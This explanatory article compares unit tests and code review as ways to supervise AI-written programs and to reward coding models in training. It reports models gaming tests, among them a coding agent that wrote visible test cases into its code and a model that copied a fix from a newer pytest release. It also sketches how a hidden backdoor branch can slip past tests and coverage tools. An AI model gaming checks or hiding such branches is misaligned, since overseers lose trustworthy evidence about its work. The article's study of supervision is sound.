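# Unit tests and code review as supervision of programs written by AI

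## How tests and code review judge a program written by a model

Unit tests and code review are the two ordinary ways of checking a computer program. A unit test automatically runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In code review, someone other than the author reads the program's source code and judges it. Programmers relied on both long before language models wrote software. Developers now also use them to supervise the models, using the results to decide which of a model's programs to keep and to guide its further training.

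Researchers usually class test results as outcome supervision, which is feedback based only on the final result. They tend to class reading the source code as process supervision, which is feedback on the steps that lead to the result. Whether these labels fit programs is disputed, and so is which check deserves more trust.

### How a verdict becomes training

Coding models learn largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training steps of 1,568 tasks each, most of them coding tasks. The model attempts each task 16 times, which makes about 25,000 attempts per step. The basic reward for a coding task is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

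Training adjusts the model according to the gap between each attempt's reward and the average reward of its group of 16. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25, and the model shifts towards whatever the four passing attempts contain. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the gaps are zero and Xiaomi's team drops the group. Unless something corrects for it, a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same +0.75 as a correct one.

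A verdict can also be used to choose among finished programs without changing the model. For example, Agentless, a system that repairs bugs in existing software, generates up to 40 candidate repairs and a test that reproduces the bug, then uses the test to filter the candidates (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*).

### Four tests and three programs

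A specification is a statement of what the program must do. For example, a function might be required to return yes if a given year is a leap year and no if it is not. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* gives the rule of the Gregorian calendar, which is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not. A specification is complete if it rules out every wrong result. This one is complete for all years after 1582, when the calendar was introduced, but for 1500 one would first have to decide whether the rule applies. Most real tasks don't come with a specification this complete.

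Suppose a model has to write this function and has access to four tests: 1900 (no), 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). Here are three programs it might produce in Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division and `!=` means "is not equal to".

```python
# Program A
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

# Program B
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)

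# Program C
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900
```

All three pass all four tests. Anyone who knows the rule and reads the code sees at once that B and C are wrong. B only lists the tested years that should get a yes. C correctly checks divisibility by 4, but its only exception is the one tested century year for which that check gives the wrong answer.

B and C behave quite differently. Of the 97 leap years between 2001 and 2400, B gets only 2024 right. C is wrong for only three years in the whole period, 2100, 2200 and 2300. It is right for every year from 1801 to 2099, so people could use it for decades without noticing an error. The comp.lang.c FAQ's *Question 20.32*, written for programmers in the language C, even accepts plain divisibility by 4 for programs that will only handle the years 1901 to 2099.

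B uses special-casing, which means it recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected answers without a general method. Special-casing is the extreme form of test overfitting. A program overfits when it passes the tests used to write or select it but fails on other inputs that the specification covers. C also overfits, but less crudely.

### What a test can decide

A program's input-output behaviour is the result it gives for each input, regardless of how it computes that result. Tests sample this behaviour. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, includes this sampling in its definition of testing, which checks a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite domain. O'Reilly's *Unit Testing*, which describes practice at Google, uses "unit test" narrowly to mean a test of something small, such as a single class or method. Researchers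 also use the term for the tests that judge coding models, which often exercise much more than that.

A test needs both an input and a way to decide whether the program's result on that input is right, which is called an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and allows it to be partial, giving a verdict on only some inputs. In the four tests above, the oracle is a stored answer. A trusted reference program can also serve as the oracle. For example, a test can run A and the new program on the same years and compare their results.

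A third kind of oracle is a property that correct answers must have. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for each. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, so a tester could draw years at random and check that each gets the same answer as the year 400 years later. A always passes. B fails if the draw includes 1600, 1624, 2000 or 2024. After 1582, C fails only on 1900 (compared with 2300), and a random draw may well miss it. A program that returns no for every year also passes, because the property doesn't specify which years are leap years.

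Checks can be wrong in two ways. In a false pass, a check accepts a wrong program, as the four tests accept B and C. In a false failure, it rejects a correct one. (Many papers call these false positives and false negatives.) Barr and colleagues compare an oracle with an ideal one that is always right. They call it sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that it gives no false passes, and complete if it accepts everything correct, which differs from the completeness of a specification. They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both. False failures do occur in real test suites. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team's study of rewards for coding models, includes among its examples of bad tasks tests that require a typing error as the expected output.

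### Visible and held-out tests

The Qwen Team's pipeline takes such tests from pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. It separates each accepted change into the repair and the tests that came with it, restores the code to its state before the repair, and asks the model to redo the work. The tests have to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the repaired code. This shows that they distinguish those two versions, but not that they match the task as described.

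The model can see visible tests while it writes the program. Held-out tests are hidden from it and run afterwards. For the leap-year function, 2028 and 2100 would be useful held-out tests only if used together, because B correctly answers no for 2100 and C correctly answers yes for 2028.

Ahmed and colleagues give an example from real software. A user of the web framework Django had reported that a page displayed stored data in Python's own notation instead of JSON, a common data format. A model wrote a test containing one ordinary value, and a model then revised a repair until it passed that test. The revised code converts the value to JSON and shows an empty placeholder if the conversion fails. One of the held-out tests uses a value that JSON cannot express, which the page should display as it is. The revised code fails this test because it shows the placeholder instead.

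Whether a test counts as unseen validation depends on how it was used. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) concludes that a test which helped to shape a program is still worth keeping on record but can no longer count as unseen validation. Scores on visible and held-out tests can differ widely. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other agents, eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. In one of those runs, the agent had written the two visible cases into the code.

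### What a reviewer looks at

Google requires review for almost every change to its code. The reviewer checks that the change works correctly and efficiently, is well designed, has proper tests and is easy to understand. Google's engineers consider understandability more important than correctness, since others will read and maintain the code for years. Much of what reviewers look for therefore doesn't affect what the program returns for a given input. If A were rewritten as forty tangled lines that return the same answers, it would still pass every test.

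Reviewers also rely on tests, so testing and code review are less separate in practice than in arguments about them. Bender explains in *Testing Overview* that a reviewer with a thorough set of tests can confirm that each case has a passing test instead of working through every case mentally.

The reader need not be a person. A model reviewer is a language model that reads code and grades it; many papers call it an LLM judge. Xiaomi's team uses one on some of its coding tasks. It assigns a solution score for the quality of the program and a behaviour score for how the model went about the work, and the training reward is the product

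reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score.

A program that passes its tests and gets scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns their product, 0.4, but a program that fails earns nothing, however well it reads. This reviewer reads the code and also has the execution results as evidence, because it works inside the environment where the program runs.

The behaviour score depends on the trajectory, the record of the files a coding agent read, the commands it ran and the edits it made while writing the program. In one case that Xiaomi's team reports, the task was to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest. The model installed a newer release of pytest, where the developers had already fixed the bug, and inspected its code. A fix copied this way can pass every test and look fine to a reviewer who sees only the finished code, but the trajectory shows the copying.

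### Outcome and process supervision

The two terms come from work on mathematical reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models to solve school math problems by writing out their reasoning line by line. Outcome-based feedback covered only the final number, while process-based feedback covered every step, including the last. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes the same distinction in terms of rewards. When each step of an attempt has its own reward, process supervision reveals all the rewards and outcome supervision reveals only their sum.

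A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Uesato and colleagues report that an earlier model made at least one wrong step in 14 per cent of the solutions whose final answer was correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a later comparison on harder mathematics, calls such false passes the main weakness of checking final answers, but notes that its own problem set arguably exaggerates them.

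In programming, a test result looks like the equivalent of the final number. It shows whether the function returned "no" for 1900, but not how it got that answer. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classifies running test cases as outcome supervision. It gives the example of a sorting program that passes every test but uses a needlessly slow method. Outcome supervision would mark that program as a success.

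The source code resembles the written-out reasoning, because each line is a step from input to result. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, used programming as an example when it argued for supervising process. It said programmers expect an algorithm to do what they intend because they have reasoned about what each function and line does. A reviewer who rejects B for its list of years is objecting to a step, and can do so without finding a wrong output.

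### Three views

One view is that we should keep judging programs by tests and work on making the tests stronger. If B and C pass, four tests were too few, and adding tests for 2028 and 2100 rules out both. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, gives similar advice for generating code from a description. It recommends basing the reward on running the program wherever an oracle is available, and using other signals as support.

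People who prefer reading the source reply that the error in B was visible before anyone thought of a fifth test. Ought's broader argument supports this view. It expects systems trained on outcomes to eventually game whatever measures the outcome, and it wants supervision to rest on understanding what each part does.

"Process" and "outcome" can also be seen as relative to how someone describes the task. A function that checks for leap years is the method if the task is to say whether 2024 is a leap year, where the outcome is "yes", but the function is itself the outcome if the task is to write it, and the process is then found in the trajectory that produced it. Loose usage makes this view tempting. Yu and colleagues, for example, treat the two kinds of supervision as ends of a continuum, and their outcome reward includes the length and complexity of the code, which a tool measures from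 the source without running it.

Much of the disagreement is about facts concerning programs and models. One question is whether anyone can write tests so complete that no wrong program passes. This looks feasible for a leap-year program and much less feasible for the Django page. Tests and reviewers also often disagree about the same program, so another question is which of them catches more wrong programs.

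Over many thousands of training attempts, a model can learn what gets past a check. The Qwen Team doubts that any single check is sufficient. In its view, tests are easy to run and fairly hard to game, but they capture only a small part of what the user wanted. Model reviewers capture more of it but become easier to exploit as the model improves. Human experts capture what the user wanted and are hard to game, but there are too few of them to grade 25,000 attempts per training step.

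## The case for supervising by tests

A test runs the program, so its result is a fact about what the program does. Anyone who runs the four leap-year tests on C gets the same four results, however tidy the code is and however many programs were tested before it. Reviewers get tired and disagree about style. People who favour tests conclude that most of the effort put into reading code would do more good if put into writing better tests.

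### Where human attention goes furthest

The simplest argument for tests is that they take less human time than reviewing every program. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 25,000 programs in one of Xiaomi's training steps would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Someone has to write the tests, but only once per task, and the same tests can be used on all 16 attempts and on every later model's programs. A model could review all 25,000 programs, but finding out how often its grades are right would still take people or tests.

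Ivan Vendrov made a broader argument in reply to Ought's case for supervising process. Vendrov doubted that systems built from well-understood steps stay easier to reason about as they grow. Given the outcome and environment a machine-learning system had been optimised for, Vendrov expected to predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable human-written system with thousands of lines of code. Both can fail catastrophically on inputs an adversary selects, but Vendrov thought such inputs were probably easier to generate automatically for the learned system, and so easier to guard against. Vendrov therefore found it plausible that limited human supervision is better used to specify the outcome than to specify and improve complicated processes.

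Vendrov offered this judgement without measurements, and it compares learned systems with code, whereas here the model's product is itself code. Part of it still applies, because the behaviour of a program of several thousand lines is hard to predict from its source, whoever wrote it, and property-based tests can generate inputs for it automatically. But knowing what a program was optimised for helps only if the target was good. B was written to pass four tests, and we can't infer from this what it does with 2028. Vendrov's advice to work on the specification is aimed at this weakness.

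Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback when "a reliable and complete evaluation metric" is available, and process-based feedback otherwise. In one of their examples, computer chip layout, engineers can measure a layout's area and power consumption and optimise for those, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Outcome labels can also take much less work to produce. In their experiment on school mathematics, a final answer took one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, while a written-out solution took hundreds.

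The leap-year function meets the condition in this rule because only its answers matter, and a trusted calendar program can supply the right answer for any year. For the Django page in Ahmed and colleagues' example, the available tests were incomplete, and the model's own test was not a good guide to what the user needed. So the rule supports using tests for some programs but doesn't establish how many.

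### Rice's theorem and its limits

Reading code also faces a limit in principle. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of a program's input-output behaviour, such as returning yes for exactly the leap years. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

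The leap-year case shows why. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program follows the leap-year rule. For any program P and input x, one could write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then applies A's formula. This new program gives the correct answer for every year if P stops on x, and never gives an answer if P runs forever. The procedure could therefore be used to determine whether any program P stops on any input x. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

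A model that reviews code is a procedure, so the theorem applies to it directly. Whatever method it uses, it will misjudge some programs or fail to reach a decision about them.

The reply is that code written to be read is easier to check than an arbitrary program. Programmers break their work into short functions with helpful names, and a reviewer can send back anything that is hard to follow. A competent reviewer would reject the program that runs P for no reason. Rice's theorem rules out only procedures that give the right answer for every program, so it doesn't rule out a reviewer who may answer "I can't tell". Such a reviewer will send back some correct programs.

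Rice's theorem also limits testing, because a finite set of tests is a procedure too and cannot determine how a program behaves on infinitely many inputs. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to prefer tests to reading the code. The better argument for tests is that, under the right conditions, they let us calculate how much doubt remains about the program's behavior.

### What a run of passes shows

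Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in real use. A tester draws n held-out inputs independently from that same use. The chance that the program passes every test is

(1 − p)^n.

A program with a failure rate of 3% has just under a 5% chance of passing all of 100 tests. For n tests, the failure rate that gives a 5% chance of passing them all is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If all n tests pass, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% describes the method, which would pass a program with a higher failure rate less than one time in twenty.

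The rule is also used in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without one, the upper limit on the risk is 3/n, provided n is above 30.

We can check the calculation for the leap-year programs, because the Gregorian rule gives the correct answer for every year. The years from 1 to 9999 include 2,424 leap years. B recognises two of them, so it is wrong about 2,422 years, or 24% of the range, and eleven tests on years drawn at random from that range are enough to catch it with 95% probability. C is wrong about only 74 years, or 0.74% of the range. These are the century years not divisible by 400, apart from 1900. C passes 100 random tests 48% of the time, and catching it with 95% probability takes about 404 tests.

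C can pass 100 tests and still fail on other inputs, because 100 passes only support a failure rate below 3%. A computer can run 404 tests, or three million, almost at once, and three million passes would lower that limit to one in a million. But each test needs an oracle, a source of the correct answer. A reference program can supply three million answers with little effort, while working out even 404 by hand is a lot of work for a person.

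The guarantee also depends on where the inputs come from. If people only ask about the years 1801 to 2099, C is always right, and accepting it based on tests drawn from that use is correct. If a bank starts using C to schedule payments in 2100, the earlier passes are little evidence that C will be right for those dates.

Programmers usually pick unit test inputs where they expect trouble, as with 2028 and 2100, rather than at random, which can be far more efficient. Three tests drawn at random from the century years alone would catch C about 98% of the time, since it is wrong about 74 of the 99. But the tester has to know that leap-year programs go wrong on century years, and a reviewer uses the same knowledge to spot the error in C's source. The 3/n guarantee also doesn't apply to hand-picked tests, because they don't represent ordinary use.

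### When the model has seen the tests

The 3/n rule needs held-out tests, because B is certain to pass its four visible tests however often it fails on other inputs. Visible tests can still provide a guarantee if there are many of them and the program is short. Blumer and colleagues established the basic result in *Occam's razor* (1987).

The proof is a matter of counting. There are at most 2^b different programs that are b bits long. Any one of them with an error rate above r passes n random tests with probability at most (1 − r)^n, which is no more than exp(−rn). The chance that at least one of these bad programs passes everything is therefore at most 2^b × exp(−rn). Setting this equal to a small number d and solving for r gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − d, every b-bit program that passes all n tests satisfies

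error ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n.

The count included every program of that length, so it makes no difference how the model found this one or whether it read the tests first. The tests must still be drawn at random from the inputs that matter.

The formula in A is 54 characters long, which is 378 bits at 7 bits per character. With b = 400 and d = 0.05, the numerator is about 280, so passing 10,000 visible tests limits the error rate to 2.8%. Passing 100 tests gives an uninformative limit of 280%, and the limit only drops below 100% at 281 tests. This version requires someone to fix the length in advance. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives a version without that requirement, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the limit at 10,000 tests for a program as long as A's formula.

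The bound guarantees nothing useful about a lookup table. Suppose B's list grows to cover every visible test. About a quarter of random years are leap years, and storing a year up to 9999 takes 14 bits, so the list grows by about 3.4 bits per test. Each test then adds about 2.4 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which keeps the bound above 200%. This changes only when the table starts to run out of new years to list, and by then it is close to being a correct program. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, the table never runs out. Kearns and Vazirani observe in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* that a learner can always match its examples by storing them in a table, but that nobody should expect the table to predict anything. *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, summarizes the positive side of the result roughly as "it suffices to compress".

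Scott Aaronson discusses a related argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A lookup table big enough to hold a conversation would not fit in the observable universe. Some critics therefore argue that a compact program that could hold one would need to be able to represent abstract concepts, learn, and reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but declines to say whether such a program would be conscious. Supervising by tests requires only the weaker claim that a short program that passes a great many varied tests is probably using a general method.

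But shortness is a poor guide when there are few tests. B's formula has 20 characters, C's has 30 and A's has 54. Anyone who chose the shortest program that passes the four tests would choose B.

Shortness matters only because there are few short programs, as Cosma Shalizi points out in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). The proof works just as well for a small collection of very long, complicated programs, provided someone fixes the collection before seeing the tests.

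This is useful when a model writes several programs and we use held-out tests to choose among them. With k candidates, ln k replaces b ln 2 in the bound. If one of 40 candidates passes all n held-out tests, its error rate is below about 6.7/n with 95% confidence, compared with 3/n for a single program. Choosing from 40 programs therefore takes a little over twice as many tests as checking one, for the same bound. The table gives the limits for programs that pass every test, assuming the tests are drawn at random.

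| Tests passed | One program, held-out tests | One of 40 programs, held-out tests | Any 400-bit program, visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6.7% | no limit |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.67% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.067% | 2.8% |

Singhal and colleagues tried this kind of selection on 13 tasks, each with a hidden yes-or-no rule, such as whether a number with up to 100 digits is prime. A model saw 100 labelled examples and wrote up to five Python programs. The researchers used another 100 held-out examples to choose one program, then tested it on 10,000 fresh examples. With GPT-5-Thinking, which could also use tools, the chosen program was right every time on 10 of the 13 tasks. It scored 96.9% and 80.6% on two others, and no better than guessing on the last, which was based on a cryptographic function.

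The team also trained a small neural network directly on 100,000 examples of some of the same tasks. In one task, the answer depended on whether an unknown set of ten positions in a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. The network got every training example right but only about half of the new strings, so its training score was no guide to its accuracy on new strings. When the team tested programs, 100 held-out examples were enough to pick out a good one.

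This is strong evidence that tests can identify a correct program when the model proposes plausible ones. Without tools, the same model reached 100% on only one task. Singhal and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on how likely the model is to propose a good program, since selection cannot help if all five candidates are bad. Their tasks also had exact labels and short solutions, which makes them very different from the Django page.

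### Learning from final results alone

Tests might work well for judging finished programs but poorly for training the models that write them. If an attempt takes twenty steps and fails, the final test result does not show which step was wrong. Many researchers expected learning from such results to need vastly more data than learning from step-by-step feedback.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie challenge this expectation in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They consider a learner that has a fixed record of attempts, each of H steps, and sees only their total rewards. Their method looks for a set of step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then uses these estimates as if someone had labelled every step. They prove that the error this introduces, when estimating how well a new way of acting would do, is at most of the order

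H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new way of acting takes an action in a situation to how often the record contains that action there.

C concerns single steps. Imagine twenty steps with two options each, where the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. The recorded choices are random, and the best policy always picks the first option. At each step, the best policy picks that option twice as often as the record does, so C = 2, but only about one recorded attempt in a million follows the best policy throughout. The proof shows that learning from totals need not depend on how rare these complete attempts are, although researchers had feared it would.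 This is because many attempts pass through the same situation with different steps before and after it, so if the learner credited the wrong steps, its totals would not fit all of those attempts.

Outcome supervision is therefore statistically no harder than process supervision under these coverage conditions, up to polynomial factors in H, the number of steps in an attempt. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) finds that outcome supervision needs more data by one factor of H, or roughly twenty times as much for attempts of twenty steps.

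Coding models usually learn from their own attempts, not from a fixed record. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for this setting, again under a coverage condition. It also constructs problems with only two steps where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.

One reason to be careful in applying these results to programs is that a program often gets no partial credit for its correct steps. One wrong line can make every test fail. Ren and Xie show that if an attempt succeeds only when every step is right, a learner may need a number of attempts that grows like 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even with good coverage of single steps. With twenty steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 attempts to get reasonably close to the best policy. This is a worst case, in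 which the recorded attempts almost never succeed. A model that already passes in 4 of its 16 attempts is in a much better position, because it has complete successes to learn from.

The second concerns how language models write. They add one token at a time, and each new situation includes all the text so far, so two different programs never end in the same situation. As Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note, a record that covers single steps must then also cover whole attempts, so it must already contain programs much like the ones we want. Their theorem still holds, but it loses most of its advantage.

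Training on outcomes can still teach a model something about steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that write out their thoughts about a piece of reasoning and then predict whether its outcome is right. The models are rewarded only for the prediction. If a model predicts well, and the outcome depends closely on whether each step is correct, its thoughts must contain information about the steps. The argument is weaker if the model can predict the outcome by a shortcut, or if wrong steps often lead to right outcomes. B is an example of the second problem, because it passes its tests by a wrong method.

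These results don't cover tests that accept wrong programs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assume that each recorded total is the sum of the true step rewards. Ren and Xie allow noise, but only if the totals are right on average. B receives a reward of 1 every time it passes the four leap-year tests, although it is wrong about a quarter of all years. A learner that fits these rewards perfectly has learned what the tests accept, and more attempts will only reinforce its estimate that B deserves the full reward.

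## The case for supervising by reading the source

The case for reading the source starts from the trust that programmers place in code they have reasoned through. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, writing for Ought in 2022, took this trust as a model for supervising AI. They compared it with engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope, which rested on understanding its modules and the plan for deploying it.

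Stuhlmüller and Byun also favored supervising in this way because it can work for tasks whose results come too late to learn from, such as forecasts over several decades. For a program, the missing results are mostly those for untested inputs.

### From four years to every year

A's formula uses the year only to check whether it is divisible by 4, by 100 and by 400. These checks sort all years into four groups, and A has to give every year in a group the same answer. The four tests happen to include one year from each group:

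- 2023 is not divisible by 4.
- 2024 is divisible by 4 but not by 100.
- 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400.
- 2000 is divisible by 400.

Someone who has read A's code can therefore conclude from the four passed tests that A is right for every year. A tester who hasn't read the code can't conclude this, because B and C pass the same tests. B and C both name particular years in their code, so C's answer for 1900 doesn't show what it will answer for 2100.

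The conclusion is only as reliable as the reviewer's reasoning, and reviewers make mistakes. Most programs are also harder to divide into cases than A.

### Branches that tests don't reach

Reading can still help with a messier program. In the Django example, the model's own test never reached the branch of the repair that handles values JSON cannot express. A reviewer who sees the branch can ask which values would end up there and whether an empty placeholder is right for them, even if the reviewer hadn't thought of such a value beforehand.

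Some branches are almost impossible to reach by chance. Here is A with two extra lines:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 6148914691236517205:
        return True
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The long number is odd, so the right answer for it is no. If the input can be any 64-bit number, there are 2^64 possibilities, or about 1.8 × 10^19. The chance that a billion random tests include this one is

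10^9 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^−11,

which is about 5 in 100 billion. At a billion tests per second, a tester would need about 400 years for an even chance of finding the error. A reader finds it in the second line.

The 3/n rule is still correct here. After a billion passes, it puts the failure rate at no more than 3 in a billion, and the true rate is far lower. In a calendar program the error would hardly matter. But if the function checked passwords, the constant would be a master key, and whoever planted it would enter it on purpose. A failure rate for ordinary use is a poor guide to what happens when someone chooses the input.

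Testers can partly address this with a coverage tool, which records which lines run during the tests and would report that `return True` never ran. The programmer could get around this by joining the condition to the last line with `or`, so that every line runs in every test. Other tools collect constants from the code and try them as inputs, which would work here, but these tools also examine the source. The programmer could get around these tools by comparing a scrambled version of the input with a scrambled constant. A reader then couldn't work out which input triggers the branch, but could still see that the program treats some secret input differently.

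### Side effects, speed and ease of change

A function can return the right answer for every input and also upload the user's files. Tests that compare answers will not detect the upload unless someone also monitors the network, but a reader can find it because it has to appear somewhere in the code. Speed is easier to test because anyone can time a program, but timing covers only the inputs they try. A reader who sees one loop over the data inside another knows that twice as much data will take roughly four times as long.

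Most defects that reviewers find concern how easy the code is to understand and change. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters of them did not affect the software's visible functions. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which classified more than 1,400 changes in two projects, found a similar ratio. Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that running a program cannot reveal these defects, and that finding them is worth more in software with a long life. About three quarters of the findings from a typical review would be of no use for a script that someone will run once and delete.

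Maintainers care about these defects when models write the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 model-written changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to judge repairs to real software. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They could reject a change for poor code quality or for breaking other code, but also for failing to do its main job. Some rejections probably reflected taste or chance, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR therefore reports the models' scores relative to that 68%.

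### The 2022 experiment on school mathematics

These examples show what a reader can find in a finished program. To test whether feedback on steps also produces better models, Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on about 7,000 school math problems in two main ways. For process supervision, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, the model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the procedure.

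Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions to every new problem, and the most common answer counted as its final answer. For each model, human raters read solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly and marked the first serious mistake in the reasoning.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |

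The two models gave correct answers about equally often, but the outcome-trained model more often reached them by faulty reasoning. In one problem, it had to work out how many face masks a person uses in two days at 6 a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12.

The ranges in the table show how much the raters disagreed. The lower figure includes only mistakes that both raters marked, and the upper figure includes mistakes that either rater marked. The ranges overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

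Outcome labels carried some information about steps. Uesato and colleagues trained another model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Replacing the plain check of final answers with this model's scores during training cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%.

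They warned that training on final answers would probably do less for reasoning in most other fields than in mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a right answer is fairly good evidence of right steps, but in other fields a bad step may improve the result.

### Wrong programs with right outputs

There seem to be many more wrong ways to reach a right result with a program. When Uesato and colleagues mention such "spurious solutions", they cite a paper about programs. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017), Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues trained a model to turn a sentence about a picture into a short program that returns true or false. A random program is right about half the time. Each sentence came with four pictures, so the team required the right result on all four, which reduced the chance of passing by luck to 1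 in 16. The four leap-year tests give the same protection against a function that guesses yes or no at random.

Richer outputs don't remove the problem. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) used instructions such as moving the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. The training data gave the scene before and after, but not the program. On average, at least 1,600 programs produced the right final scene for each example, and almost none of them expressed what the instructions meant. For instance, a program could pick out the man by his red shirt instead of his yellow hat. Guu and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in a general-purpose language such as Python.

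But these counts don't measure how often a trained model would write the wrong programs. A model trained on a lot of ordinary Python will probably write something like A far more often than most of the alternatives. Adding tests also rules out more of them.

What matters for training is how often sound and unsound attempts pass. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work this out for training that compares attempts within a group. Suppose a fraction p of the attempts use sound reasoning. Sound attempts get the right result with probability α, and unsound ones with probability β. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, and sound attempts beat it on average by

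(1 − p)(α − β).

Outcome rewards therefore favour sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β, even though nobody looks at the reasoning.

With visible tests, α can easily be smaller than β. A lookup table like B always passes the tests it copies, so β = 1. If half the group are honest attempts that pass 80% of the time and the rest are lookup tables, the average reward is 0.9. Honest attempts then score on average 0.1 below this and lookup tables 0.1 above it, so training moves the model towards lookup tables. Good held-out tests reverse this, because lookup tables fail them. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce wrong reasoning.

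### Whether the result still holds

Newer experiments still find that models trained on outcomes reach right answers by unsound reasoning. But they don't replicate the earlier finding that process supervision makes little difference to final results.

Wen and colleagues report the most favourable evidence for outcome training. They counted an attempt at a competition problem as a success only if its answer was correct and a model graded its reasoning as correct too. By this standard, a model trained on final answers beat the same model without that training on two recent sets of problems, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But when they repeated the training themselves, the model learned to answer nearly all of the easier problems correctly, and a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

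*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a small model, one trained with rewards for correct final answers and the other with rewards from a grader model that read the whole solution and scored it against criteria for that problem. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem in a hard competition, the first version found a correct answer with sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, and the second did so for 62.6%. The second version also found more correct answers when only the final answer counted.

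The title refers to solutions that wander and then suddenly state the right answer, often apparently from memory. They resemble the stored answers in B. Training on the criteria made such solutions 71% less common. However, a stronger model wrote the criteria and supplied the scores used to train the grader, so Mang and colleagues can't fully separate the benefit of grading the reasoning from the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

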